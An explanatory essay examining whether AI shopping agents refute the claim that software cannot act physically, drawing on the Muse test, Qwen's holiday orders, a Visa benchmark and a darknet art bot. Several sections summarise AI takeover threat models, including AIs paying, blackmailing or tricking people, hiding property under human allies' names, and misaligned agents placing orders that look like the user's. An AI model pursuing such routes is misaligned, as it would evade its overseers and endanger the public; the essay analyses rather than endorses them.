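# Consumer shopping agents and the claim that AI can turn money into physical effects

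## What does it mean to say that software cannot act in the physical world?

A shopping agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that selects goods or services and handles some or all of the steps of buying them for a user. Most shopping agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers connect the model to a web browser or a shop's ordering system, so that some of its output becomes clicks and form entries. Consumers now use these agents to order groceries, meals, household goods and services, and people and vehicles deliver the goods to their doors.

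These purchases bear on an older argument about whether advanced AI could physically harm humanity. Skeptics often object that AI is only software, that software cannot act in the physical world, and that AI therefore cannot physically endanger anyone. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) lists this among the technical objections to worrying about AI, as "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes newcomers to the debate as very focused on the fact that computers have no arms and legs.

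These worries are usually about a misaligned agent, meaning an AI agent that pursues aims its developer and user did not intend. The mismatch can be small, as when an agent meant to save its user money buys a year's supply of rice because the unit price is low. It can also be much larger. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is about AI systems that disempower humans entirely.

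### How much the user hands over

Some shopping agents only recommend products. A user asks for a dishwasher detergent that suits hard water, and the agent replies with a few products and links. The agent has only produced text, and nothing is delivered unless the user places an order.

Other agents search the shop's catalogue, fill a basket with the brands and quantities they have chosen, pick a delivery slot and stop at the payment page, where the user reviews the basket and confirms. This confirmation is a purchase approval, which means a person's agreement to one particular purchase before payment. It is a better check on the agent when the person reads the basket closely. Someone who scrolls through forty grocery items in three seconds and confirms has formally approved all of them, but probably hasn't checked most of them.

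Under a standing permission, the user sets limits in advance (say, up to $80 a week, from one supermarket, food and cleaning products only), and the agent buys within them without anyone confirming each purchase. Every order still depends on a human decision, but the user may have made that decision weeks earlier, about a whole class of purchases rather than that particular order.

A single product can offer all of these arrangements, and a user can mix them, for example by requiring approval for expensive purchases but letting the agent buy milk on its own. The arrangements differ in how much human judgement remains between the agent's choice and the payment.

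### One grocery order

Suppose a user asks an agent to get the ingredients for lentil soup for six people, delivered before seven this evening, for under $40. The order passes through six steps.

The instruction comes from a person. In this case she types it a few hours before dinner, but if she had given the agent standing permission to buy things, it could be a rule she wrote a month ago and has since forgotten.

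Software chooses the items. The model turns "lentil soup" into a list of lentils, onions, carrots and stock, searches the catalogue, and picks among the results. It makes many decisions the user never thought about, such as whether to buy red or brown lentils, and whether to buy two small tins or one large one.

Software handles both sides of checkout. The agent enters the address and delivery slot and submits the basket, and the shop's system checks stock, prices and whether a van or courier covers that street. If the user has chosen to approve purchases herself, she does so at this stage.

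To pay, the agent supplies card details or a payment token, a substitute card number with restricted uses that lets the agent pay without seeing the real one. The bank's computers then approve or decline the charge, normally within seconds and without any employee looking at it.

Picking and packing is the first physical step in filling an order. In a supermarket, a worker walks the aisles with a handheld device that lists the items, bags them, and deals with any that are out of stock, such as red lentils. In some warehouses, machines bring the goods to the packer or do much of the picking, but much of this work still requires people.

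Finally, a courier usually accepts the delivery job on a phone, collects the bags and drives them to the address. In some places, a small robot or a drone covers the last stretch.

People handle the start and end of the order, and software does nearly everything in between. Software also decides which picker gets which list and which courier gets which job. Each of the six steps can serve as a checkpoint, where a person or system can refuse the order, delay it or trace it to someone. For example, the shop can reject the address, the bank can decline the card, and the courier can turn down the job.

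### Three claims that share a slogan

"Software can't act in the physical world" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The strict version of the claim is that software cannot cause physical effects at all. The argument is that a language model only produces text, which cannot move objects, so someone else causes whatever happens next. On this view, when a shopping agent orders lentils, the picker and the courier get them to the kitchen, and it is a mistake to give the model any credit.

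Named defenders of the strict version are hard to find. The economics blogger Noah Smith came close to it in a 2023 post on his blog Noahpinion, *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race: It's just a chatbot, dude*. He argued that LLMs run only when a person prompts them, and that it was unclear what one left running would do "except just keep producing reams and reams of text". This claim is narrower than the strict version, which covers all software, because it concerns only what the chatbots of early 2023 would do if left alone. A Noahpinion reader who praised the passage also raised the obvious objection that people will build AI that works by itself because it is more useful than AI they have to supervise. Smith was less optimistic three years later in Asia Times, where he discussed humanity's eventual disempowerment and wrote that he had always expected something posthuman to replace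 us at some point.

In the dependence version, software can have physical effects, but only through people, who can refuse. Katja Grace gives the most careful argument of a similar kind in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob can do this because he lives in a society that has stored up knowledge for millennia and lets him use its banks, shops and communications; his own intelligence explains almost none of it.

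Grace infers that an AI system as clever as a person, or somewhat cleverer, would also get most of its power from its dealings with society. Its power would then depend on the "affordances", as she calls them, that people grant it, such as being able to own property, earn wages, trade, or get people to listen. People may choose to grant very few, partly because they cannot yet verify what an AI system values, which makes it risky to employ one. If AI systems do earn money, Grace expects that it may well go to their owners.

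Bob's advantage over Alice is that he can place orders, so Grace's argument depends on how far people let software do the same, and under what conditions. She still considers existential risk from AI (the risk that it ends or permanently cripples human civilisation) "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone concludes that it is overwhelmingly likely. She guesses that AI systems would beat humans at absorbing information and at coordinating with one another. In one of the futures she sketches, distrust keeps them weak, but their persuasiveness creates a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

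Apart from any question of consent, AI also depends on people for the physical work that keeps it running. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, observed in his newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity. One reader replied that this would soon change. Improvements in robotics do weaken this argument, but they don't obviously weaken Grace's.

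Proponents of the insufficiency version concede still more. They accept that software may act physically and may find people willing to help it, but argue that what it can do through ordinary channels is too limited to cause a catastrophe. Lee is the clearest proponent. His target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. In his review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, also in Understanding AI, Lee divides their argument into three steps: people are on the way to building AI of superhuman intelligence, such AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He thinks sceptics outside the industry are too relaxed about the first step, but he considers the second the weakest.

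Lee's reasons are mostly about resources. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare a contest with superintelligence to a game of chess, but Lee points out that chess players begin with identical pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin at a "massive material disadvantage" to governments and large companies. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were smarter than the politicians they served, but it took a government to enrich the uranium, and none of the physicists had much political power after the war. Lee adds that intelligence cannot replace slow real-world experiments in fields like biology. He also argues that people facing a hostile AI could consult other AIs, since he expects rival laboratories to release comparable models within a few months of each other.

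Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a simpler argument of the same type, which Yampolskiy quotes. Shermer says that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe. A grocery order also depends on a sequence of contingencies, but it is a short one, and shops and banks have worked hard to make sure orders go through.

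### The standard reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that an AI that can reach users or the internet is not confined to its owner's servers, because it could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare it to the crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI with direct internet access could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer.

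Yudkowsky and Soares offer two early cases of LLMs getting groups of people to act. In one, several models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited humans to it. In the other, a model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They also cite users' protests when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, which tended to flatter them, as a hint of the loyalty an AI might win on purpose. These cases of persuasion and error were harmless. To get from them to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a forecast that a superintelligence might need no more than a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

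Karnofsky asks the same question ("How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?") without assuming superintelligence. He assumes only that AIs can do what a person working remotely can do. Such systems could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and make money through research and trading. Their allies could rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect.

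Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on how many AIs there could be. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He asks readers to imagine a similarly large and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to take down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about the AIs. He explicitly assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it.

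Payment and deception answer the dependence version in particular. People can refuse to help, but they may see no reason to if they are paid well or don't know what the job is for. Answering the insufficiency version requires either Karnofsky's numbers or the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Grace regards this as an open empirical question. The world's AI systems probably cannot take over if together they add up to slightly more than John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, but they probably can if they add up to a million human civilisations.

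Lee had read Karnofsky and was not persuaded. In a comment under his own essay, he supposes that the AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks what it does next. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the skills to build a robot army will figure out what they are building, and some will report it. A remote island has no port or airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Lee is combining two versions of the objection. People can refuse to help, and the project is so large that they will probably find out at some point that they should.

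Several of Lee's readers thought he was overestimating how much people need to know. One gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where staff pick and pack items as a machine directs and would not know if the directions came from a rogue AI. Lee, apparently, replied that this was a good example but that he had trouble seeing how it could lead to anyone taking over the world. Another reader said that he could already, from his desk, earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. He expected "extreme economic pressure" against any defence that relied on nobody letting an AI spend money.

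## What have shopping agents bought, and what arrived?

Agents have been able to order groceries for consumers since at least January 2025, when OpenAI released an agent called Operator as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers only. Instacart (2025), a North American grocery delivery company, announced the same day that Operator could shop on its platform. In Instacart's example, someone planning an Italian-themed party asks for a linguine and clams recipe, then has the agent fill a cart with the ingredients.

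Instacart's existing shoppers could fill an agent's order just as they filled anyone else's. Instacart had more than 600,000 of these workers, who collect groceries from store shelves and deliver them, and it claimed that more than half the time one was already at or near the store when a customer ordered. The announcement was advertising, though, and Instacart did not report how many orders Operator placed or how many were delivered.

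According to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, OpenAI let shoppers check out directly inside ChatGPT for a while, then dropped this in 2026 and had retailers set up their own apps instead. It later launched a new set of agents, called Dots, that can also shop. A test of a rival product provides more useful evidence of what happens after an order.

### Five gifts for an invented family

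Meta launched its personal agent Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse can send emails, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user. Most earlier autonomous agents were aimed at people with some technical skill, but Muse takes simple prompts and has a free basic plan. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reported more than 2.5 million American downloads after about two weeks. By late November, worldwide downloads had passed 10 million.

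Reuters (2026) tested Muse between 9 and 20 November by asking it to buy holiday gifts for five fictional family members. Muse had a budget of $200 and instructions to have everything delivered by 23 November. It asked about the recipients, suggested gifts, and requested approval before buying anything. It bought five items.

| Item | Shop | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nike sneakers | Dick's Sporting Goods | $68 |
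| Headphones | Best Buy | $33.73 |
| Decorative pillow | Lowe's | $32.64 |
| Educational sorting cube | Michaels | not reported |
| Replacement for a skincare set | Sephora | not reported |

Muse stayed within the budget. The three known prices total $134.37, so the other two items cost at most $65.63 together.

Muse's suggestions were useful but sometimes odd. For the athletic shoes, it set a $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and suggested only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas only after Reuters prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60.

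Muse had more trouble paying for products than choosing them, and got stuck 11 times while finalising purchases. It tried and failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, even though Ulta is working with Meta to build a software connection for such purchases. Muse then bought from Sephora, another Meta partner. Ulta told Reuters that its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests, while Meta said it was "inaccurate" that Ulta was blocking Muse.

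Muse found graphic T-shirts for $19.99 and a cube toy for $17 at the department store Kohl's, but could not buy them because Kohl's does not support purchases by outside agents. At Walmart, a login requirement narrowed the choice of toys. Muse could not scan Target's site for suggestions, and Amazon had blocked it in September over how it handled customers' credentials.

Reuters did not list all 11 failures. If each was a single attempt to pay, Muse completed five purchases in 16 attempts, or just under a third. But when a purchase failed at one shop, the user could often still get a similar gift from another. Muse used Sephora instead of Ulta, and it bought the sorting cube from Michaels after trouble at other shops.

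The instruction required delivery by 23 November, so Muse had to pick items that would arrive in time. Two of the five items met the deadline, two came a day late, and the last had still not arrived when Reuters ran the story at the end of November. Reuters gave no cause for the delays. The test had no human shopper for comparison, and a person who ordered the same headphones from the same shop might have waited just as long.

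The Reuters test was small, covering one agent, one invented family and five purchases in a busy season. Reuters did not try Dots or Claude Duet, a competing agent from the AI company Anthropic. The test is useful because an outside organisation followed each purchase from the instruction to the doorstep. At least four times, a typed request to the agent led to the delivery of a physical object.

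### Nearly 200 million orders in China

The largest burst of agent shopping on record probably took place in China during the Lunar New Year holiday of February 2026. The e-commerce group Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for incentives to get people used to buying things through Qwen, its AI app. From 6 February, anyone who updated the app or invited a new user could get a 25-yuan voucher for a free milk tea. More than 300,000 beverage shops accepted it, including Heytea, Nayuki's Tea and Luckin outlets.

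Demand overwhelmed the app's systems on the first day and frustrated new users, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The article's photograph from that Friday shows delivery drivers lined up outside a milk-tea shop in Zhengzhou. An attached summary reports more than ten million orders within nine hours, but Caixin labels it AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the reporting.

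Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba's news site, Alizila, reported more than 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February. Nearly half came from counties and rural areas. About 1.56 million people aged 60 or over used the app to make their first online purchase.

Dividing Alibaba's 3 billion yuan campaign budget by 120 million orders gives 25 yuan an order, the value of one milk-tea voucher. That is an upper limit on the average subsidy, since some of the budget may have gone to other parts of the campaign. Still, it suggests that a typical order in the first week may have cost the customer little or nothing.

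By the end of the holiday the total was nearly 200 million orders, according to EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026), a report on the website of Alibaba's home city. Even if the same budget had all gone on free drinks at 25 yuan each, it would have covered only 120 million orders, leaving up to 80 million without a full voucher. So people seem to have used at least some of their own money for tens of millions of orders.

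Most purchases were small and cheap. The holiday count includes 55 million cups of milk tea, 35.16 million cups of fruit tea and 11.38 million cups of coffee. That is about 101.5 million drinks, or roughly one for every two orders. Customers also bought more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs, which someone had to pack and move. At 60 grams each, that is about 50 million eggs.

The total also includes orders that involve no delivery. Qwen users could book flights and buy cinema tickets in the same app, and Alibaba counts these alongside groceries and drinks. A cinema ticket has a physical effect of a sort, because someone goes to the cinema, but 200 million orders does not mean 200 million deliveries. Alibaba also did not publish the share of orders that arrived late, arrived wrong or never arrived. The evidence that order fulfilment was strained but continued comes from the Zhengzhou photograph and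 from the videos and online reports of chaos in takeout shops that Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) mentions.

"AI orders" can also suggest more independence than Qwen had, since the user still chose the drink and approved the purchase. The user told the chatbot they wanted a milk tea, and it suggested drinks from nearby shops. The user then picked one and said how they liked it. Qwen already had the location and delivery address of anyone using Alipay, a payment app closely tied to Alibaba, and these users could pay with one tap. EHangzhou reports that a purchase took two or three turns of conversation, less than half the usual number of steps in an ordinary app.

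Muse had to deal with retailers that had never agreed to serve it, while Qwen dealt mostly with Alibaba. Alibaba owns the grocery chain, online supermarket, ticket platform and travel service that Qwen used, and it counts Alipay as part of its wider ecosystem, so these businesses had little reason to turn the agent away. This probably explains much of the difference between Qwen's campaign, with 120 million orders in six days, and the Muse test, in which 11 of 12 attempts failed. The agents' abilities matter less to that difference.

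It is less certain whether people kept ordering this way. The research firm QuestMobile estimated that more than 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February, but daily use fell again after the holiday, according to online news reports cited by Michigan Public. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, ordered milk tea through Qwen, received it, and went back to Doubao, a chatbot from Alibaba's competitor ByteDance. Chinese technology companies were using promotions to get people to try their apps, and Morgan Stanley put the top apps' combined spending on holiday promotions at more than $1.1 billion.

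### Choosing the right television

The payments company Visa (2026) released a benchmark (a standard test) in November that covers purchases harder to choose than a milk tea, such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. Each of 22 AI models from 12 laboratories attempted 15 shopping scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs.

In each scenario, the customer has a list of requirements but volunteers only some of them. For example, a customer who wants a television mentions a relative's brand recommendation and their own membership with a supplier. They don't mention their budget, the video format of their family recordings or their games console, so the model has to ask. If no product fits, it should decline to buy. A model passes only if it uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision about whether and what to buy.

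The models passed 57.2% of runs. The best passed 37 of 45 (82.2%) and the worst passed 13 of 45 (28.9%). Asking questions seems to have mattered a lot, since the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged 70.2%, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The gap between the five most expensive models to run (67.1%) and the five cheapest (50.2%) was smaller.

Roberts (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents running on models from Google and Meta tied for first, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent finished sixth with 64%. Roberts also noted that the customer was an AI agent. This makes scenarios easier to repeat, but a simulated customer may well be more patient and consistent than a real one. Visa invited the public to take the same test but announced no human pass rate, so it is hard to say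 how much worse the agents were than an ordinary shop assistant.

Models that passed a scenario once often failed it on another try. A model passed all three attempts at the same scenario only 34.2% of the time. That figure would be about 19% (0.572 cubed) if every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, the average pass rate. It would be 57.2% if each model either always passed or always failed a given scenario. The actual result is between the two, so some models were fairly dependable on some scenarios, but many other pairings were unpredictable. Consistency matters more than the average score to a user who wants to give an agent standing permission to buy things every week.

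Visa also found that 54% of failed runs, roughly 230 runs or 23% of the total, still ended in a purchase. Visa's description of these runs includes cases in which the model bought something without first finding out everything the customer needed, so some of the products may have suited the customer. Some press reports described the runs more narrowly, saying that in all of them the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements.

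None of these purchases moved any money or goods. The benchmark tests how well an agent chooses, and Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. A high score is therefore not evidence that an agent could have paid at Ulta or that the parcel would have arrived on time. Visa sells services for agent shopping and has an interest in showing that the field needs better standards, but it made the test public and shared it with the main model developers for comment.

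A television with the wrong video format is a nuisance for the user, who will probably return it. It also shows that an agent's mistakes can have physical effects as easily as its successes, since a courier will deliver the wrong television as promptly as the right one.

### How many people shop this way

Estimates of how common agent purchases are differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Reuters cites a Salesforce report that found 8% of American shoppers use agents for purchases. It compares this with 39% in China, where the payments company Global Payments asked whether shoppers had made purchases with AI agents. The figures come from different companies' surveys, so the exact ratio means little. A large gap is still plausible, because Chinese companies tie their chatbots closely to payment and delivery.

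The wording of a survey question can matter a lot. In 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company and ROI Rocket surveyed more than 2,000 American consumers and found that 10% had completed a purchase using AI, as the payments news site The Paypers reported. Salesforce's later figure is lower, even though agents had become much easier to get. The most likely explanation is that "using AI" includes people who asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the item themselves.

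Bain estimated in November 2026 that agents accounted for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, repeats the 0.4% figure. The share of transactions can be much lower than the 8% of shoppers who use agents because someone who lets an agent buy one pair of headphones counts as a user even if they place their next fifty orders themselves.

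Bain's two percentages imply that the average agent purchase is worth half as much as the average online purchase. Other companies report the opposite. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that Muse shoppers spend an average of $200 an order. COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, an article on a Turkish cryptocurrency news site, reports that Forter, a fraud-prevention company, measured $221 for agent orders over the Thanksgiving weekend and $98 for orders that people placed directly. One possible reason for the difference is that Bain's estimate is global. If it includes millions of cheap drinks from China, they would pull the average down.

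How large agent shopping looks depends a good deal on whether one counts orders or money. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that the research firm eMarketer expects purchases that agents complete from start to finish to reach $1.44 billion in the United States in 2026. At Zuckerberg's $200 an order, that would be about seven million orders in a year. Qwen took 120 million orders in six days, but at 25 yuan each they would have been worth only about $430 million.

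AI tools are expected to influence far more sales than they complete. Salesforce expected their suggestions to influence $75.8 billion of sales in the seven days up to Cyber Monday, more than fifty times what eMarketer expects American agents to buy in the whole year. In most of those sales, presumably, a person read a recommendation and then bought the product themselves. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, which Digiday also cites, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they would not do it at all.

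Use is growing quickly from this small base. Forter recorded 115 times as many agent orders between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as in the same period of 2025. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) estimates that agents could account for 15% to 25% of American e-commerce sales by 2030, which would require similar growth for some time.

COINTURK also reports less dramatic figures from the same weekend. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, but those orders made up well under 1% of all purchases. Stripe saw agents' spending through its digital wallet, Link, rise by 95% from the previous Friday to Black Friday. A third of the people who shopped that way on Black Friday were doing so for the first time. Adobe estimates that all American online retail spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two Fridays. Total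 spending grew faster than agents' spending through Link, so people seem to have done an even larger share of the buying themselves on the busiest shopping day of the season.

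## What do these orders show about the objection?

Agents still place well under 1% of online orders, but the objection that software cannot act in the physical world is about what is possible, so even a few deliveries can count against it. The argument from shopping orders has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agent can issue a paid order.
2. Firms fulfil paid orders without asking who or what composed them.
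3. Fulfilling an order moves physical objects.
4. So software with access to money can cause physical effects.

None of the premises has to be true of every order. The conclusion follows if all three hold for at least one.

### Testing the premises

Muse completed five purchases in the Reuters test, so agents can place paid orders at least some of the time, but a sceptic could ask how much of the work software does. When the AI search company Perplexity launched a shopping agent called Buy with Pro in November 2024, a spokesperson acknowledged "human oversight providing occasional support", according to How-To Geek's *Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent Proves Unreliable in Early Tests*. A TechCrunch reporter who paid for toothpaste from Walmart learned three hours later that it had sold out. A second order took eight hours to confirm. Perplexity would not explain how the service worked, so a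 successful purchase through it is weak evidence that software handled every step up to checkout.

People also have to set an agent up before it can buy anything. The payments news site PYMNTS tried Muse on three basic errands at its launch, and Muse struggled with all of them. *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*, the site's article on the test, blames the preparation rather than the AI's reasoning. The user had to share credentials through a secure link and connect apps one by one, and the checkout still failed. The "access to money" in the argument's conclusion therefore includes a good deal of work by people.

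The premise about firms is the easiest to attack. It is false if it covers all firms, because some do ask. *Why do all the new shopping bots recommend the same gift* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that Amazon blocked outside AI bots from its site and sued Perplexity. Since October 2026, Walmart has required shoppers to sign in to its website before completing a purchase through Muse.

These firms' objections are about data and who keeps the customer. Amazon objected to how Muse handled customers' data, while Kohl's and other retailers are building their own assistants so that they can see and control shopper data, according to the Reuters article *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026). The article mentions no retailer that turned Muse away because of what someone might do with the goods. Sephora, a Muse partner, presumably knew that software would be placing orders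 and wanted the business. A more defensible premise is that, for most ordinary goods, some firm will fulfil a paid order without caring who or what composed it.

The law gives sellers little reason to care whether software placed an order. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* (2000), two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This rule comes from a uniform act that every American state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a model law with a similar rule, but it binds nobody until a country enacts it.

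These rules let a court enforce a contract that software made, but they don't oblige a shop to sell. UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional exception, under which a seller cannot rely on an agent's order if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the customer didn't expect it. This could apply if an agent ordered 4,000 tins of lentils for a household that had never bought more than four. A seller in a country with this exception has good reason to query an order like that, but much less reason to query a plausible order that happens to be wrong.

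The premise that fulfilling an order moves objects needs only a small correction, because some orders involve no delivery and others never arrive. All three premises held for the Muse purchases that arrived.

### Software that bought things at random

Software was placing orders long before language models existed. By the 1990s, manufacturers' computers could send orders to their suppliers' computers without an employee reviewing each one. In 2012 the developer Darius Kazemi wrote a program to buy him things from Amazon at random. It spent $50 a month on books, CDs and DVDs, according to Stuff's *Shop-bot replicates the experience of drunkenly browsing Amazon*. The first shipment contained some very mechanical music and a book by someone known for modelling the human mind. Kazemi found it "sort of creepy", according to the blog post *Amazon Random Shopper*.

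Two years later, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo of the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik tried something similar with a program called the Random Darknet Shopper. It shopped on Agora, an anonymous market on the darknet, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. Once a week for three months, it picked an item at random, paid in Bitcoin, and had the seller post it to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, as described in The World's *The Darknet is a space for vice* (2015).

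The gallery displayed the purchases. They included a baseball cap with a built-in camera, which came from Singapore although the seller was supposedly in the United States, and a soft-drink can with a hidden compartment, which took almost a month to arrive. The program also bought a set of fire brigade master keys, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills, which cost $48.

The exhibition closed on Sunday 11 January 2015, and the public prosecutor seized the items the next day. Three months later the artists got everything back except the pills. The authorities had tested these, found MDMA, and destroyed them, according to Dazed's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*. Nobody faced charges. According to a statement by the artists, quoted by Vice, the prosecutor accepted that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to spark public debate, and that the public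 interest outweighed a small risk to other people.

Vice counted 13 purchases and described 12 of them as legal. That is hard to reconcile with the passport scan, or with the counterfeit jeans listed in *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015), by the security company Sophos. The program was shopping again later that year and bought a fake Lacoste polo shirt from Thailand for $35. Sophos' *Robot that was “busted” for buying drugs on the Dark Web* gives the program's budget as $100 a week, so the original 13 purchases can't have cost more than about $1,300.

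The Random Darknet Shopper is in some ways better evidence than the Muse test that software can cause deliveries. Reuters approved each of Muse's purchases, whereas the Random Darknet Shopper bought "automatically, uninfluenced by the artists", according to the German media-art museum ZKM's page *Random Darknet Shopper*. Weisskopf and Smoljo chose the market, the budget and the address, but no person chose the pills. The program had practically no intelligence and chose items at random.

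Software could therefore already produce physical effects before language-model agents. The agents made those effects much more general, much easier to get, and available to millions of people. Kazemi had to write a program to buy from one shop, while a Muse user can buy from several by typing a sentence. Zuckerberg said in October that more than a quarter of Muse's weekly active users shop with it.

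Generality probably matters most for the argument about danger, because random purchases are unlikely to serve a common purpose. The Random Darknet Shopper could buy master keys and ecstasy, but it would have needed extraordinary luck to buy the lentils, onions and stock for a single soup. A language-model agent can choose goods that work together towards a goal, although Visa's results suggest that it often chooses badly.

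Mass use may also matter because a shop that might look closely at a single order from software each month will probably treat such orders like all its others once it receives thousands a day.

### Is the agent only a tool?

The best reply to the argument is that the user acts and the agent is only a tool. When someone orders soup ingredients through an agent, she supplies the money, the account, the address and the aim, and the agent would have bought nothing without her. On this view, ordering lentils through software is no more interesting than ordering them by telephone.

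Lawyers and artists who have considered the question tend to agree. UNCITRAL's guide to its model law describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Its drafters avoided the word "decision" in one article so that no one would think such systems make their own decisions. Weisskopf and Smoljo told the Guardian, as quoted by Sophos, that "we are responsible for everything the bot does".

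This seems right about who should answer for a purchase, but it doesn't support the strict version of the objection, that software cannot cause physical effects at all. Tools can have physical effects, as a hammer does when it drives a nail. Anyone who calls an agent a tool for getting groceries has already accepted that it affects which groceries arrive.

The comparison with a hammer also gets weaker as the user hands over more of the choice, and a standing permission hands over most of it. Under UNCITRAL's rules, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person doesn't know about each operation. The person cannot disown the action solely because the outcome was unexpected. Lawmakers need a rule like this because the system may make a choice that the user never made.

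UNCITRAL's rule also attributes an action to a person but leaves the legal consequences, including liability, to other law. A court could have ruled on those consequences in the Swiss case, where Weisskopf argued that she and Smoljo had never possessed the drugs, but the prosecutor dropped the case.

Others can check only three of the user's four contributions. The bank can check that the money is there, the shop can check the account, and the courier can find the address, but none of them can see the user's aim. If a misaligned agent used the same account to buy something for its own purposes, the money, account and address would still be the user's, so the order could look just like one she wanted. She might well notice an odd parcel or an unfamiliar charge, but by then the shop would have sent the goods.

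The tool reply is much stronger against anyone who treats these purchases as signs of a dangerous agent. The orders are evidence that an agent can carry out the steps of a purchase, but not that it would do so for aims of its own. Muse bought sneakers because Reuters asked for gifts. The Random Darknet Shopper bought drugs that nobody had specifically requested, but it was doing exactly what it was programmed to do.

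More orders like these wouldn't settle whether an agent shares its user's aims. We would expect an agent that does to buy the right lentils, but also most misaligned agents, since they would gain nothing by buying the wrong ones. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to study situations in which an agent could gain something by departing from its instructions, and weekly grocery orders rarely offer that opportunity.

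### How the three versions fare

The strict version of the objection, that AI never turns money into physical effects, is false. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and Kazemi's parcel of books and CDs was already one in 2012. Qwen's nearly 200 million orders therefore add almost nothing on this point.

The picker and the courier moved the goods, and the software only sent messages, but its choice determined what arrived. If the agent had chosen brown lentils rather than red, the same picker and courier would have brought brown lentils to the same kitchen. A defender of the objection could still insist that only the person carrying the bag acts. By that standard, a person who orders a meal by phone doesn't act in the physical world either, and neither does a general who orders an attack by radio. The strict version may be true in that sense of "act", but it no longer gives anyone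 a reason to feel safe.

These orders fit the dependence version better, which holds that software acts physically only through people who can refuse. People did nearly all the picking, packing and driving. But this was routine, paid work, and most of them didn't know whether a person or software had put the order together, so they had no reason to refuse. Software can sometimes direct people without paying them. One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI pointed out that a rogue AI in control of Google Maps could send large numbers of drivers to places it chose, because they already trust the directions.

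Still, the orders weaken the dependence version less than their number suggests. Milk tea isn't suspicious, so it would have arrived whether every courier in China would refuse a suspicious job or every courier would carry anything. The orders are therefore very weak evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

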